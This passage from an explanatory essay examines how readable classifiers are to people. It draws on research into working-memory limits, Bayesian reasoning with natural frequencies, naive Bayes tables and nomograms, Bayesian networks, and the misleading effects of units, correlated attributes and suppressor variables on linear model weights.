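Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 6 and frozen chocolate cake 5, but fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake 4. Being fresh adds 1 point for chocolate and 4 points for carrot, so the two variables have an interaction of 4 − 1 = 3. Adding a third variable, whether the cake is iced, requires four more ratings to calculate the same quantity for iced cakes. The three-way interaction is the difference between the two results. Each further two-valued variable doubles the number of ratings and adds another layer of differences, so an interaction among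 n variables involves 2ⁿ ratings. Half of the ratings aren't enough to determine the interaction, because the other half may cancel or reverse the pattern.

Halford and colleagues showed bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics to 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience interpreting such data. Participants had to choose the wording that correctly described each interaction, for example that the difference between fresh and frozen cakes increases from chocolate to carrot. The experimenters kept the amount of reading as equal as they could by comparing a three-way interaction, which takes eight bars, with a pair of two-way interactions, which together also take eight.

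Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process a structure of four variables at most. The sample of thirty was small, but the experimenters chose participants for their expertise, so most readers of a classifier would probably not do better. According to an announcement by the University of Queensland (2005), participants' confidence fell along with their performance. The announcement also quotes a warning that overloaded workers may revert to a simplified version of a task, leave something out and so make the wrong decision. A person who simplifies a classifier this way still reaches an answer, and may not notice that it answers an easier question.

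The limit applies only to variables that people must consider together. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* describes Halford's measure, relational complexity, as the largest number of variables a person can grasp at once without dividing the problem up or chunking it. Halford chose interactions because they are hard to divide up in this way. People can work through a weighted sum one attribute at a time, because each attribute contributes the same amount whatever the values of the others.

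### Judging correlation by eye

People also have trouble putting a number on the relationship between just two variables. Jennings, Amabile and Ross (1982) showed people ten pairs of numbers at a time and asked whether the two numbers in a pair tended to rise together, and how strongly. People answered the second question by marking a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 100 (perfect relationship). The correlation, r, ran from 0 to 1. Well, Boyce and colleagues (1988), in *Prediction and judgment as indicators of sensitivity to covariation of continuous variables*, report that the answers varied widely, but that the averages roughly followed the curve

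100 × (1 − √(1 − r²)).

The curve gives 20 for a correlation of 0.6 and 40 for a correlation of 0.8. People barely noticed a correlation of 0.4, and their average rating reached the middle of the scale only when the correlation was close to 0.85.

The conclusion that people can't see moderate relationships depends on treating r as the right answer. The share of the second number's spread that remains after the best straight-line prediction from the first is √(1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.6, 80% of the spread remains. The prediction has reduced the spread by 20%, so a rating of 20 is a sensible report of how much the first number helps. Well and colleagues note that it isn't clear that r measures the strength of a relationship any better than this reduction does.

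They ran their own experiment with 40 undergraduates, who saw the commuting distances and work efficiency of 60 employees at each of three imaginary companies. The correlations between distance and efficiency were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Half the students only looked at the pairs, while the other half also predicted the efficiency of 30 employees from their distances. On average, the students who only looked rated the strength of the three relationships at 30, 33 and 57, and those who also made predictions rated it at 29, 42 and 61. Fifteen of the 40 rated at least one weaker relationship as high as or higher than a stronger one, although they could study all 60 pairs on the screen for as long as they liked.

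The predictions were much better than the ratings. For each extra unit of distance, the best straight-line prediction of efficiency changed by 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the company, and the students' predictions changed by an average of 0.07, 0.65 and 0.81. The students had learned to use the relationship without being able to state its strength. Reading a classifier requires the opposite step, going from a printed number to a sense of what it means for the cases, which this experiment did not test.

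### The six category types

Two-of-three and "exclusive or" are two of the six types of grouping that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) asked people to learn. There are 70 ways to choose four of their eight objects as one class, but many differ only in which attribute has which role, so they reduce to six types. The table uses colour, shape and size as the attributes, and the last column shows how many times attributes appear in the shortest formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not".

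| Type | Example of one class | Can a hyperplane separate it? | Mentions of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | black objects | yes | 1 |
| II | black triangles and white squares | no | 4 |
| III | black triangles and large squares | no | 4 |
| IV | objects with at least two of: black, triangular, large | yes | 5 |
| V | black objects, except that the large black triangle changes places with the large white one | no | 6 |
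| VI | objects with an odd number of: black, triangular, large | no | 10 |

In the classic results, type I was easiest to learn, followed by type II, the "exclusive or" grouping. Types III, IV and V were harder and roughly equal, and type VI was hardest.

Jacob Feldman (2000) proposed that a concept's difficulty depends on its *Boolean complexity*, the length of the shortest logical formula for it. He measured how difficult people found 41 types of concept and reported that difficulty rose in direct proportion to this complexity. By his count, the six types had complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the classic order. But Feldman had used shortcuts to find his formulas, and Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006 that some concepts have shorter ones. Type III needs only "black and triangular, or square and large", which mentions four features, the same number as type II, although people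 found type III harder. The true minimum lengths therefore match the order of difficulty less closely than Feldman's counts did.

Feldman's result is some of the best evidence that the length of a concept's logical description is related to how hard the concept is for people. But a richer vocabulary can shorten the description, as with "at least two of the three". Type VI becomes "an odd number of the three". People who learned type VI from examples had to discover that description themselves, while someone reading a classifier may find it already written down.

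### Whether flat boundaries are easier to learn

Two classes are *linearly separable* if a hyperplane can divide them without error. Some theories of categorisation imply that people should find such classes easier than classes that no hyperplane can separate. On these theories, a person adds up how well an object's features match a typical member of the class and accepts the object if the total is high enough, which is also how a hyperplane classifies objects.

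In four experiments, Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) found no advantage for linearly separable classes over inseparable ones. Resemblance between individual members mattered more. People learned an inseparable class with pairs of very similar members more easily than a separable class without such pairs.

Later results partly support the idea that separable classes are easier to learn. Smith, Murray and Minda (1997) argued that the earlier experiments had used small classes whose members were hard to tell apart from those of the other class. With larger and more distinct classes, they found that people did better when the classes were separable. Blair and Homa (2001) also found an advantage for separable classes when people had to sort many examples into four classes instead of two. Wattenmaker and colleagues (1986) found that separable classes became easier when a theme, such as a personality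 trait, gave people a reason to add the clues together. Readers may well accept that several small signs of honesty add up, since they have judged people that way before, but they have no such experience with adding up petal measurements.

Even when a hyperplane separates two classes perfectly, people may learn them in another way. Medin and Schaffer (1978) used objects with four yes/no attributes, written here as 1 or 0. Class A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and class B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. Weights of (2, 1, 2, 2) with a threshold of 3.5 separate them, because every member of A scores at least 4 and every member of B scores at most 3. According to Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998), in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*, a typical learner instead applies a simple rule and memorises the exceptions. One person might put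 every object with a 1 in first place into class A, which is right for seven of the nine, and memorise 0111 and 1100. Another might use the third attribute in the same way and memorise 1101 and 0110.

The evidence for this account comes from how individuals classified seven new objects after learning. People who use different rules should produce different patterns of answers, and the model reproduced the observed mixture of patterns reasonably well. A rival model, in which people compare each object with all the examples they remember, fitted the average answers equally well but did not predict the mixture. Nosofsky and Palmeri extended their model to measurements such as size and angle, where each rule becomes a cut-off on one attribute, like the iris rule "petal shorter than 2.65 cm". They don't think rules explain everything, and they aim for a model that also includes memory for examples.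 Their results still suggest that people don't naturally form a sloping boundary, which trades one attribute against another, when simple cut-offs are nearly good enough.

### Gist and exact numbers

A reader who can follow every number in a classifier may still not use the numbers to make a decision. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies *fuzzy-trace theory* to this problem. According to the theory, people form several mental representations of the same information at once. These include a *verbatim* representation of the exact details, such as "a 6.1342% chance of rain", and a *gist* of the meaning, such as "essentially no chance of rain". People prefer to decide using the least precise representation that still makes a distinction they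 care about.

Finding the right gist takes knowledge. Broniatowski imagines four classifiers for detecting malicious behaviour online, with accuracies of 26.7%, 52.4%, 73.2% and 90.7%. A novice would rank the 26.7% classifier last. A computer scientist who knows that there are two equally common classes would see that the 52.4% classifier is useless, because it is hardly better than tossing a coin, and that reversing all the answers of the 26.7% classifier would make it 73.3% accurate.

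Broniatowski's medical example uses logistic regression, a common method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. For a patient with a sore throat, the model outputs a 5 to 10% chance that the infection is bacterial and a recommendation against antibiotics. Listing the weights and the patient's symptoms, multiplying them and adding the results would give what he calls an explanation of the recommendation. From what he calls an interpretation, the doctor would learn that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may cause side effects and, if used unnecessarily, can promote resistance that harms others. These examples illustrate the theory and are not experiments on classifiers.

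### Reading a model on paper

The memory experiments of Miller and Cowan tested what people could recall after the material was removed. Cowan excluded tasks in which a display stays visible while people answer, because they can report a few items, look back and take in a few more. Someone reading a printed classifier can also look back. Applying a hyperplane with 35 weights is tedious, but the reader has to hold at most a weight, a value and a running total in mind at once. The limit of four chunks is therefore a serious obstacle when people must evaluate such a classifier in their heads, as Feng and Michie required, but not when they can use pencil and paper.

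Writing variables down helps less when they interact. Halford's participants could see the graphs throughout, so forgetting the bars does not explain their difficulty. Raemon (2019), in *What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory?"*, a forum post that discusses the study, gives an everyday example. A colleague had drawn a diagram of the many factors that affect a distributed team's productivity. Raemon could understand any small part of it but couldn't explain the whole, even while looking at it. A commenter on the post noted that plotting the variables two at a time loses the more complicated relationships.

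A person can apply a classifier without seeing how its attributes work together. For example, suppose a classifier outputs yes if an odd number of 20 attributes are present. All 20 interact, since changing any one of them reverses the answer whatever the others are. Halford's results imply that nobody could recognise the pattern in a bar graph, which would need more than a million bars. Yet a child could apply the rule by counting the attributes present and checking whether the total is odd.

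None of these experiments establishes how many attributes a readable classifier can have, and replacing a limit of seven with one of four would repeat the mistake Miller warned against. The number of attributes may matter less than how they combine and what the reader already knows about them. Ten familiar attributes whose effects add up could be easier to understand than five that interact.

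## Probability tables and class distributions

Some probabilistic classifiers leave interactions between attributes out and others keep them. Readers have trouble with both kinds, for different reasons.

### What the classifier stores

*Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier* (Možina, Demšar and colleagues, 2004) uses records of the 2,201 people aboard the Titanic, of whom 711 survived. The two classes are survival and death, and the attributes are travelling class (or membership of the crew), age group and sex. A simple probabilistic classifier learns from these records by counting. It stores the *prior* probability of each class, which is its share of all cases. The prior for survival is 711/2,201, or 32%. The classifier also stores how common each attribute value is within each class. For example, 203 of the 711 survivors (29%) and 122 of the 1,490 people who died (8%)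 had travelled first class.

Bayes' rule turns these numbers into a prediction. The vertical bar means "given":

P(class | attributes) = P(class) × P(attributes | class) / P(attributes).

The denominator is the same for every class, so the classifier only needs to compare the numerators. For a first-class passenger, the numerator is 711/2,201 × 203/711 = 0.0922 for survival and 1,490/2,201 × 122/1,490 = 0.0554 for death. The classifier therefore predicts survival, with a probability of 0.0922/(0.0922 + 0.0554), or 62%.

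The classifier stores the share of survivors who travelled first class (29%), but a reader usually wants the share of first-class passengers who survived (62%).

### How many numbers there are to read

With several attributes, the classifier needs the probability, within each class, of a whole combination of values, such as being a girl in second class. A *full joint table* gives the probability of every combination of attribute values and class. For d yes/no attributes and two classes, it has 2^(d+1) entries. These add up to 1, so the last one follows from the rest, leaving 2^(d+1) − 1 free entries.

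Naive Bayes avoids this growth by assuming that attributes are independent within each class, which lets it multiply the probabilities of the separate values. For two classes and d binary attributes, it needs one probability per attribute in each class and one prior, or 2d + 1 numbers in all.

For measurements such as petal length, a common choice is a Gaussian density, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. With d attributes, each class has d averages, d variances (how widely each attribute spreads) and d(d − 1)/2 covariances (how each pair of attributes varies together), for a total of d + d(d + 1)/2 numbers.

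| Attributes (d) | Full joint table | Naive Bayes | Gaussian, per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 63 | 11 | 20 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 21 | 65 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 41 | 230 |

Despite these totals, the full table is easier to apply to a single case than the naive Bayes table, provided the reader can find the right row. With 20 attributes, a reader of the full table finds the two entries that match the case, one for each class, and picks the larger. A reader of the naive Bayes table has to multiply 21 numbers for each class. But like the pole balancer's 162 boxes, the full table gives no overview, and few data sets could fill it, since most combinations would never occur in the training cases.

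A Gaussian density is much shorter, but its numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. Suppose two species of shell differ only in average length. In standardised units, species P averages 0 for both length and width, and species Q averages 1 for length and 0 for width. In both species, each measurement has a variance of 1, and length and width have a correlation of 0.8. Width then helps to tell the species apart, even though its average is the same in both. A shell with length 1 and width 1 has the average length for Q, but it is 2.3 times as likely to come from P, because a P shell of that length is usually wide as well, whereas a Q shell of that length usually has a width near 0. To see that width matters, the reader has to combine the averages with the covariance, and with 20 attributes each class has 190 covariances.

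Describing even the four iris measurements takes 14 numbers for each of the three varieties, plus two priors, for a total of 44. The iris rules described earlier have three cut-offs.

### Whales

Feng and Michie used vertebrates to explain what they called conditional dependency. In their example, an animal that breeds in the sea is very probably a fish, and one with no skin covering is almost certainly an amphibian, but an animal with both attributes must be a mammal, such as a whale. They gave no probabilities, so the figures below are invented, with the same prior for each class.

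| Class | P(sea) | P(no covering) | Product | True joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.0005 |
| Amphibian | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0098 | 0 |
| Mammal | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |

Naive Bayes compares the products and picks fish, with a probability of 54%, against 44% for amphibian and less than 3% for mammal. Under the true joint probabilities, mammal is 98% probable. The table's probabilities for individual attributes are all correct, but multiplying them gives the wrong answer because nearly all bare-skinned mammals breed at sea, while bare-skinned fish in this example mostly don't.

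Readers can't discover this from the first two columns alone, because for mammals P(sea) = 0.03 and P(no covering) = 0.02 are compatible with any joint probability from 0 to 0.02. The naive Bayes table gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

The full joint table contains the interaction, but finding it takes work. Feng and Michie's breeding ground attribute has three values and their skin covering attribute has four, so with three classes the table has 36 cells. A reader would have to add up the mammal cells for "sea", add up those for "no covering", divide both totals by the prior, multiply the results and notice that the true figure is 33 times larger. If the table also covered 18 other yes/no attributes, the figure for "sea and no covering" in each class would be the sum of 262,144 cells instead of a single cell, and the reader would have no reason to try that pair of attributes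 before the other 189.

Readers may also assume independence without being told to. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments in which people learned to predict which of two patients had the higher blood pressure from the drugs each had taken. Predictions from either of two drugs alone were right only 60% of the time, but predictions from a combination of the two were always right. Most people who believed that the drugs acted on the same system of the body detected this, but those who believed that they acted on different systems did not. A reader of a naive Bayes table might likewise suspect an interaction only if they already know something about the subject. In the example here, anyone who has heard of whales has that knowledge.

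The independence assumption often does little harm to data fit. Hoffrage and colleagues cite a comparison by Laskey and Martignon on 11 medical data sets, in which naive Bayes was right 80% of the time and logistic regression 79%. Classification only requires the correct class to have the largest product, so a product can be badly wrong as a probability without causing an error. But the reader can't tell from the 2d + 1 numbers whether the assumption leads to the wrong class in a particular case.

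### Reading a probability the wrong way round

Almost all the numbers in a naive Bayes table are probabilities of an attribute given a class. Psychologists have studied how well people reverse such probabilities, mostly with medical tests. In a well-known problem, 1% of women at a routine screening have breast cancer, 80% of women with cancer get a positive mammogram, and so do 9.6% of women without it. These are the three numbers of a naive Bayes classifier with one attribute, and Bayes' rule gives a 7.8% probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer. When David Eddy gave physicians the problem, 95 out of 100 estimated this probability at between 70% and 80%.

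In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued that the format was largely to blame. They rewrote the problem in *natural frequencies*, which are counts from a single imagined group. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. The reader no longer has to multiply by the 1%, because the counts already reflect how rare cancer is.

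They gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. An answer counted as correct only if both the number and the written working were right. With probabilities, the students solved 16% of the problems in the usual version and 28% in a shorter version that directly gave the probability of a positive result and the probability of having both cancer and a positive result. With natural frequencies, they solved 46% and 50%, respectively.

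The mistakes were often systematic. In the usual probability version, 69 of the 433 answers were right, and 67 repeated the hit rate. Others only multiplied the hit rate by the prior, or subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. In the cancer problem, these three mistakes would give 80%, 0.8% and 70.4%. Someone who reads the 29% in the Titanic table as a first-class passenger's chance of survival is making the same mistake as the students who repeated the hit rate.

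Later averages are lower in both formats. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 90 comparisons from 30 papers that confirmed the advantage of frequencies. Its averages, as reported in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), are 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with frequencies. The gain is 20 percentage points, compared with gains of 30 and 22 in the original study, and about three quarters of people still fail with frequencies. In their own experiment, Weber and colleagues found that many participants translated the frequencies back into probabilities and then got stuck. They suspect that participants learned to do this from years of school exercises with probabilities.

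Results vary a lot between groups. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, 36% of 577 students answered correctly with probabilities and 68% with natural frequencies. An hour's training raised the result for probabilities to 64%. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 students and found that frequencies mainly helped the more numerate ones. Visual aids can also help. In *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) report that the meta-analytic averages rise to 26% for probabilities and 47% for frequencies when people get a visual aid.

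Frequencies seem to help only when the reader has to reverse a probability. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, a trial with 245 participants, found no significant difference in comprehension between people who had to convert percentages in summaries of medical evidence into frequencies and people who had to convert frequencies into percentages. Neither task involves reversing a probability, since the reader only changes 15% into 15 out of 100, or back. Fenwick and colleagues also report a study by Stegmüller and colleagues in which people judged joint probabilities, such as the chance of having cancer and testing positive. Probabilities worked better than frequencies in three of the five displays tested. The entries of a full joint table are joint probabilities, so people may find a single entry fairly easy to understand, but the table's size is a bigger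 obstacle.

### Natural frequencies with more than one attribute

Hoffrage and colleagues extended the cancer problem by adding a second test, an ultrasound that is positive for 95% of women with cancer and 4% of women without it. The problem's five percentages are the 2d + 1 numbers of a naive Bayes classifier with two attributes, and anyone who solves the problem from them must multiply as naive Bayes does. A woman with two positive results has a 67% probability of cancer. The participants were advanced medical students without pocket calculators. Only 6% of those who saw the percentages got the right answer, compared with 38% of those who saw natural frequencies. Over four problems of this complexity, the averages were 7% and 45%.

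The experiment was a stricter test than classification, because an answer counted only if it was right to within rounding. A doctor using the classifier might need to know only whether cancer is more probable than not, and more of the students might have managed that. Still, if 94% of advanced medical students can't work out the probability from five numbers, a table of 41 numbers is unlikely to be "evaluable in the head".

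Natural frequencies can't solve this for large classifiers. To answer the question about two positive tests, the reader needs to know how many women with two positive results have cancer and how many don't. Hoffrage and colleagues supplied those counts and left out the counts for other combinations of results. A complete tree of counts for ten yes/no attributes and two classes has 2,048 entries on its lowest level, and one for 20 attributes has over two million. These entries are the cells of the full joint table. The format that people find easiest to reason with is therefore practical only for a few attributes, as Hoffrage and colleagues acknowledge.

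The Titanic counts have the same limitation. Readers can easily calculate the survival rate of first-class passengers (203 out of 203 + 122) and of women (344 out of 344 + 126), but not of first-class women, because the table counts each attribute separately.

### Adding up log-odds

A defender of naive Bayes can reply that nobody has to read the raw probabilities. Kononenko (1992), in *Naive Bayesian Classifier and Continuous Attributes*, already listed among the method's advantages that it can explain a classification as a sum of information gains, one for each attribute. Možina and colleagues derive a related sum. They apply Bayes' rule to a class c and to its alternative, and divide one result by the other. P(attributes) cancels, leaving the odds of c. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

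log odds(c | attributes) = log odds(c) + Σ log [P(aᵢ | c) / P(aᵢ | not c)],

where aᵢ is the value of attribute i. Each term is that value's contribution. A positive one raises the odds of c, and a negative one lowers them.

The overall odds of surviving the Titanic were 711/1,490, or 0.48. In first class they were 203/122, or 1.66. The first-class odds are 3.49 times the overall odds, and the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.25, is the contribution of travelling first class. Možina and colleagues rescale the contributions so that the largest, 1.74 for being female, becomes 100 points.

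| Value | Survived | Died | Contribution | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 203 | 122 | 1.25 | 72 |
| Second class | 118 | 167 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Third class | 178 | 528 | −0.35 | −20 |
| Crew | 212 | 673 | −0.42 | −24 |
| Child | 57 | 52 | 0.83 | 48 |
| Adult | 654 | 1,438 | −0.05 | −3 |
| Female | 344 | 126 | 1.74 | 100 |
| Male | 367 | 1,364 | −0.57 | −33 |

A *nomogram* is a diagram that lets people do such a calculation with rulers. Each attribute has a horizontal line, and each of its values is marked on the line according to how many points it gets. The user adds the points for one case, finds the total on a scale at the bottom and reads the probability printed beside it. A child in first class has 72 + 48 = 120 points, which gives a probability of about 80%. The user can leave out an unknown attribute because it counts as 0 points. The attribute with the greatest possible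 influence, here sex, has the longest line. Demšar, Zupan and colleagues had earlier made a nomogram for cancer patients (*Naive Bayesian-based nomogram for prediction of prostate cancer recurrence*, 1999).

This improves mental fit because the points run from attribute to class, the direction readers want, and adding whole numbers is much easier than multiplying decimals. Možina and colleagues expect non-experts to understand nomograms easily because the display is simple and people compare positions along a line more accurately than slices of a pie chart. They base this expectation on the design, not on measurements of readers. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* gives some reason for caution. In that trial, 329 people rated information about a medical test as less comprehensible when it was given as odds and likelihood ratios (median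 −15) than as natural frequencies (median 19). The contributions in a nomogram are logarithms of likelihood ratios. Points on a ruler may be easier to understand, but the trial didn't include them.

Points are also easy to mistake for changes in probability. Being a child is always worth 48 points, but this raises the probability of survival from 32% to 52% for someone about whom nothing else is known, and from about 91% to 96% for a female passenger in first class. Users get the right probability if they use the scale at the bottom, but they can't judge the effect on a case from the points alone.

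A nomogram also cannot restore an interaction that naive Bayes has left out. When Možina and colleagues compared their diagram with one for logistic regression, which fits all its weights together, the only noticeable difference was the position of "crew". All the crew were adults and most were men, so the attributes are far from independent. The crew get −24 points partly because most of them were men, who were likely to die, and a male crew member then loses another 33 points for being male.

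The vertebrate example shows the problem more clearly. In a nomogram for telling mammals from fish, "sea" would contribute log(0.03/0.6), or −3.0, and "no covering" would contribute log(0.02/0.02), or 0. A reader would conclude that skin covering is irrelevant and that the whale is a fish. According to the true joint probabilities, the two values together should contribute log(0.02/0.0005), or +3.7. No pair of separate contributions from the naive Bayes table adds up to that figure.

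Long lists of attributes are also hard to interpret. The *Nomogram* tool in Orange, a current data-mining package, outputs ten selected attributes by default and shows only the best-ranked ones when there are too many. This keeps the diagram readable, but if the classifier still uses the omitted attributes, the points a reader adds up will not match its prediction. The sum of contributions is also a hyperplane, so it shares the problems of weighted sums.

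### Storing only some of the combinations

A classifier can be a compromise between naive Bayes and the full table, storing probabilities only for the attribute combinations that seem to matter. Agarwal and Hudson (2017), in *Probability Series Expansion Classifier that is Interpretable by Design*, average probabilities measured for single attributes, pairs, and selected groups of three and four, giving more weight to probabilities that are close to 0 or 1 or are based on more cases. On four standard data sets, the method was about as accurate as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

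They illustrate its readability with a member of the US Congress described by 16 votes. The classifier gave a 70% probability that this member was a Republican, but the member was a Democrat. The most heavily weighted combination was a yes to freezing physicians' fees, a yes on immigration and a no on exports to South Africa. In the training data, 16 Republicans and no Democrats had voted that way, a natural frequency that is easy to understand. But this combination had only 12.5% of the weight. The next was the same without the vote on physicians' fees, and it also covered 16 Republicans and no Democrats, so it must describe the same 16 people. The top six combinations together had 36% of the weight, so a reader who understood all six would still have seen only about a third of the reasons for one prediction, and some of those reasons overlapped.

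A *Bayesian network* shows the chosen dependencies as a graph. Each attribute is a node with its own probability table, and an arrow links two nodes if the table for one depends on the value of the other. Naive Bayes is the special case in which the only arrows run from the class to each attribute. Adding an arrow from breeding ground to skin covering repairs the vertebrate example, because the table for skin covering then has separate entries for animals that breed at sea. Two thirds of sea-breeding mammals have no covering (0.02/0.03), compared with about one in 1,200 sea-breeding fish (0.0005/0.6). Multiplying these fractions by the probabilities of breeding at sea gives the true joint values, and the network classifies the animal as a mammal.

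The network can stay moderate in size. If each of 20 yes/no attributes depends on the class and at most one other attribute, the network needs up to 79 numbers, against 41 for naive Bayes and two million for the full table. Each additional arrow into an attribute doubles that attribute's entries, so an attribute that depends on the class and five others has 64.

The graph shows which attributes to consider together, which neither table does. But an arrow shows only that a dependency is possible. The reader has to go to the tables to learn that bare skin counts towards mammal at sea and towards amphibian elsewhere, and the probabilities there again run from class to attribute. The direction of an arrow can also mislead. This network could represent the same probabilities with the arrow between breeding ground and skin covering reversed, so the arrow's direction is not evidence that living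 in the sea causes bare skin.

A missing arrow is just as easy to misread. In the naive Bayes version, breeding ground and skin covering are independent only once the class is known, but the lack of an arrow between them suggests that they are unrelated. The reader is trying to find out the class, and until it is known, learning that an animal breeds at sea lowers the probability that it has no covering from 34% to 3.5%, because the animal is then probably a fish.

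In the position paper *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2014), Alex Freitas considered five types of classifier that people might be able to read: decision trees, rules, decision tables, nearest-neighbour methods and Bayesian networks. He also argued that size should not be the only criterion of comprehensibility. The vertebrate example supports this. With three classes and two attributes, naive Bayes needs 17 numbers and the network with the extra arrow needs 35, as many as the full table, but a reader could learn about whales only from the larger of these two models.

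## Hyperplane weights

Naive Bayes, written as a sum of contributions, gets its weights by counting one attribute at a time. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines instead choose all the weights together, so that the sum as a whole separates the classes. Either way, the classifier has one weight per attribute and an offset b, and it puts a case in the positive class if

w·x + b > 0,

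where w·x is short for the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. For the iris boundary length + 3 × width = 10, the weights are (1, 3) and b is −10.

People tend to assume that an attribute with a large weight is important, and that the sign of the weight shows whether the attribute counts for or against the class. Both assumptions can be wrong even if the classifier never makes a mistake.

### Units

The iris weights assume measurements in centimetres. If a botanist records only petal length in millimetres, the numbers are ten times larger, so the weight for length has to drop from 1 to 0.1 to keep every flower in the same class. The weight for width is then 30 times the weight for length instead of three times.

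The overall size of the weights can be arbitrary too. Multiplying the weights and the offset by 100 gives 100 × length + 300 × width > 1,000, which picks out the same flowers. But in logistic regression the overall size matters, because the sum also determines the probability, and larger weights push the probability closer to 0 or 1.

Analysts usually deal with differing units by dividing each attribute by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. Each weight then gives the effect of a typical difference between cases. But the spread depends on who is in the data. Suppose a classifier adds 0.1 to its score for each year of age. In a general population with a standard deviation of 20 years, the standardised weight is 2. In a clinic for the elderly with a standard deviation of 5 years, it is 0.5. Age seems to matter only a quarter as much in the clinic, although each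 year still adds 0.1.

### Correlated attributes

Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, so their readings, x₁ and x₂, are nearly equal. One classifier uses the sum 3x₁ and another uses 103x₁ − 100x₂. The second sum equals 3x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂), so if the readings differ by 0.001, the sums differ by only 0.1. The classifiers will agree on almost every case. Yet someone reading the weights would conclude from the first classifier that x₂ is irrelevant and from the second that it counts heavily against the class.

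The two classifiers give different sums only when the instruments disagree. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9, the sums are 3 and 13. If the training data contain no such cases, both sets of weights fit the data equally well, and retraining on slightly different data may replace one with the other.

Many learning programs reduce this instability by penalising large weights, which is one form of *regularisation*. A penalty on the squares of the weights rules out (103, −100) and favours (1.5, 1.5). These weights are more stable, but they can mislead anyone who ranks attributes by weight. A third attribute with a weight of 2 would rank first, even though the two instruments measure the same quantity and their weights add up to 3.

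Brain imaging has many pairs of correlated measurements. According to *Improving clinical interpretability of linear neuroimaging models through feature whitening* (2026), the weights for the left and right halves of a symmetrical region, or for the volumes of grey matter and fluid within one region, often reflect what the two measurements share rather than what each contributes.

### Suppressor variables

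An attribute can also have a large weight when it has no relationship with the class at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel picks up the signal of interest, s, together with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

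x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose one channel records x₁ = s + d, where s is the signal and d is noise from the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. Let s and d be independent, each with a variance of 1. Half the variance of x₁ is noise, so it is a mediocre guide to the signal by itself, with a correlation of only 0.71. The correlation between x₂ and the signal is 0, so x₂ is useless by itself. But x₁ − x₂ is exactly s, so the best weights are (1, −1). A reader who judged importance by the size of the weights would wrongly conclude that the heartbeat channel contains as much signal as the first channel.

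Statisticians call an attribute like x₂ a *suppressor variable*, because a model can use it to suppress the noise in another attribute. Shell width was a suppressor in the example of the two shell species, which have the same average width. The best weights for length and width in that example are in the ratio 1 to −0.8.

A suppressor's weight can have either sign, and it can be larger than the weight of the attribute with the signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, and they raise the correlation to 0.92. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a formula for such cases, where the noise is normally distributed and only the first attribute differs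 between the classes:

w₂ / w₁ = −c σ₁ / σ₂

Here c is the correlation between the noise in the two attributes, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. In the example, c is about −0.77 and σ₁ is 2.6 times σ₂, which gives the ratio of 2. All three quantities describe the noise, so moving the classes closer together or further apart would not change the suppressor's relative weight.

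*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes how a classifier's weights could mislead a doctor. In its example, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of its blood marker differs between the sexes. If the normal level is 3 units higher in men, a good classifier gives the marker a weight of 1 and being male a weight of −3. The negative weight corrects for the difference in normal levels, but a doctor might conclude that men are less prone to the disease.

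Suppression works because the disturbance becomes informative once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 3, then s is 0 when d is 3, and s is 3 when d is 0. In the study of causes, x₁ is called a *collider*, a variable affected by two separate influences. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon. It also notes that older definitions of a suppressor partly contradict one another. Its own definition is broader than the one used here because it allows a suppressor to carry some information about the class.

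### Turning weights into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues distinguish *backward* models, which calculate the signal from the attributes as a classifier does, from *forward* models, which describe how the signal shows up in the attributes. The weights belong to a backward model, but a reader who wants to know which attributes contain the signal needs a forward one. They also derived a way to convert a linear backward model into a forward model.

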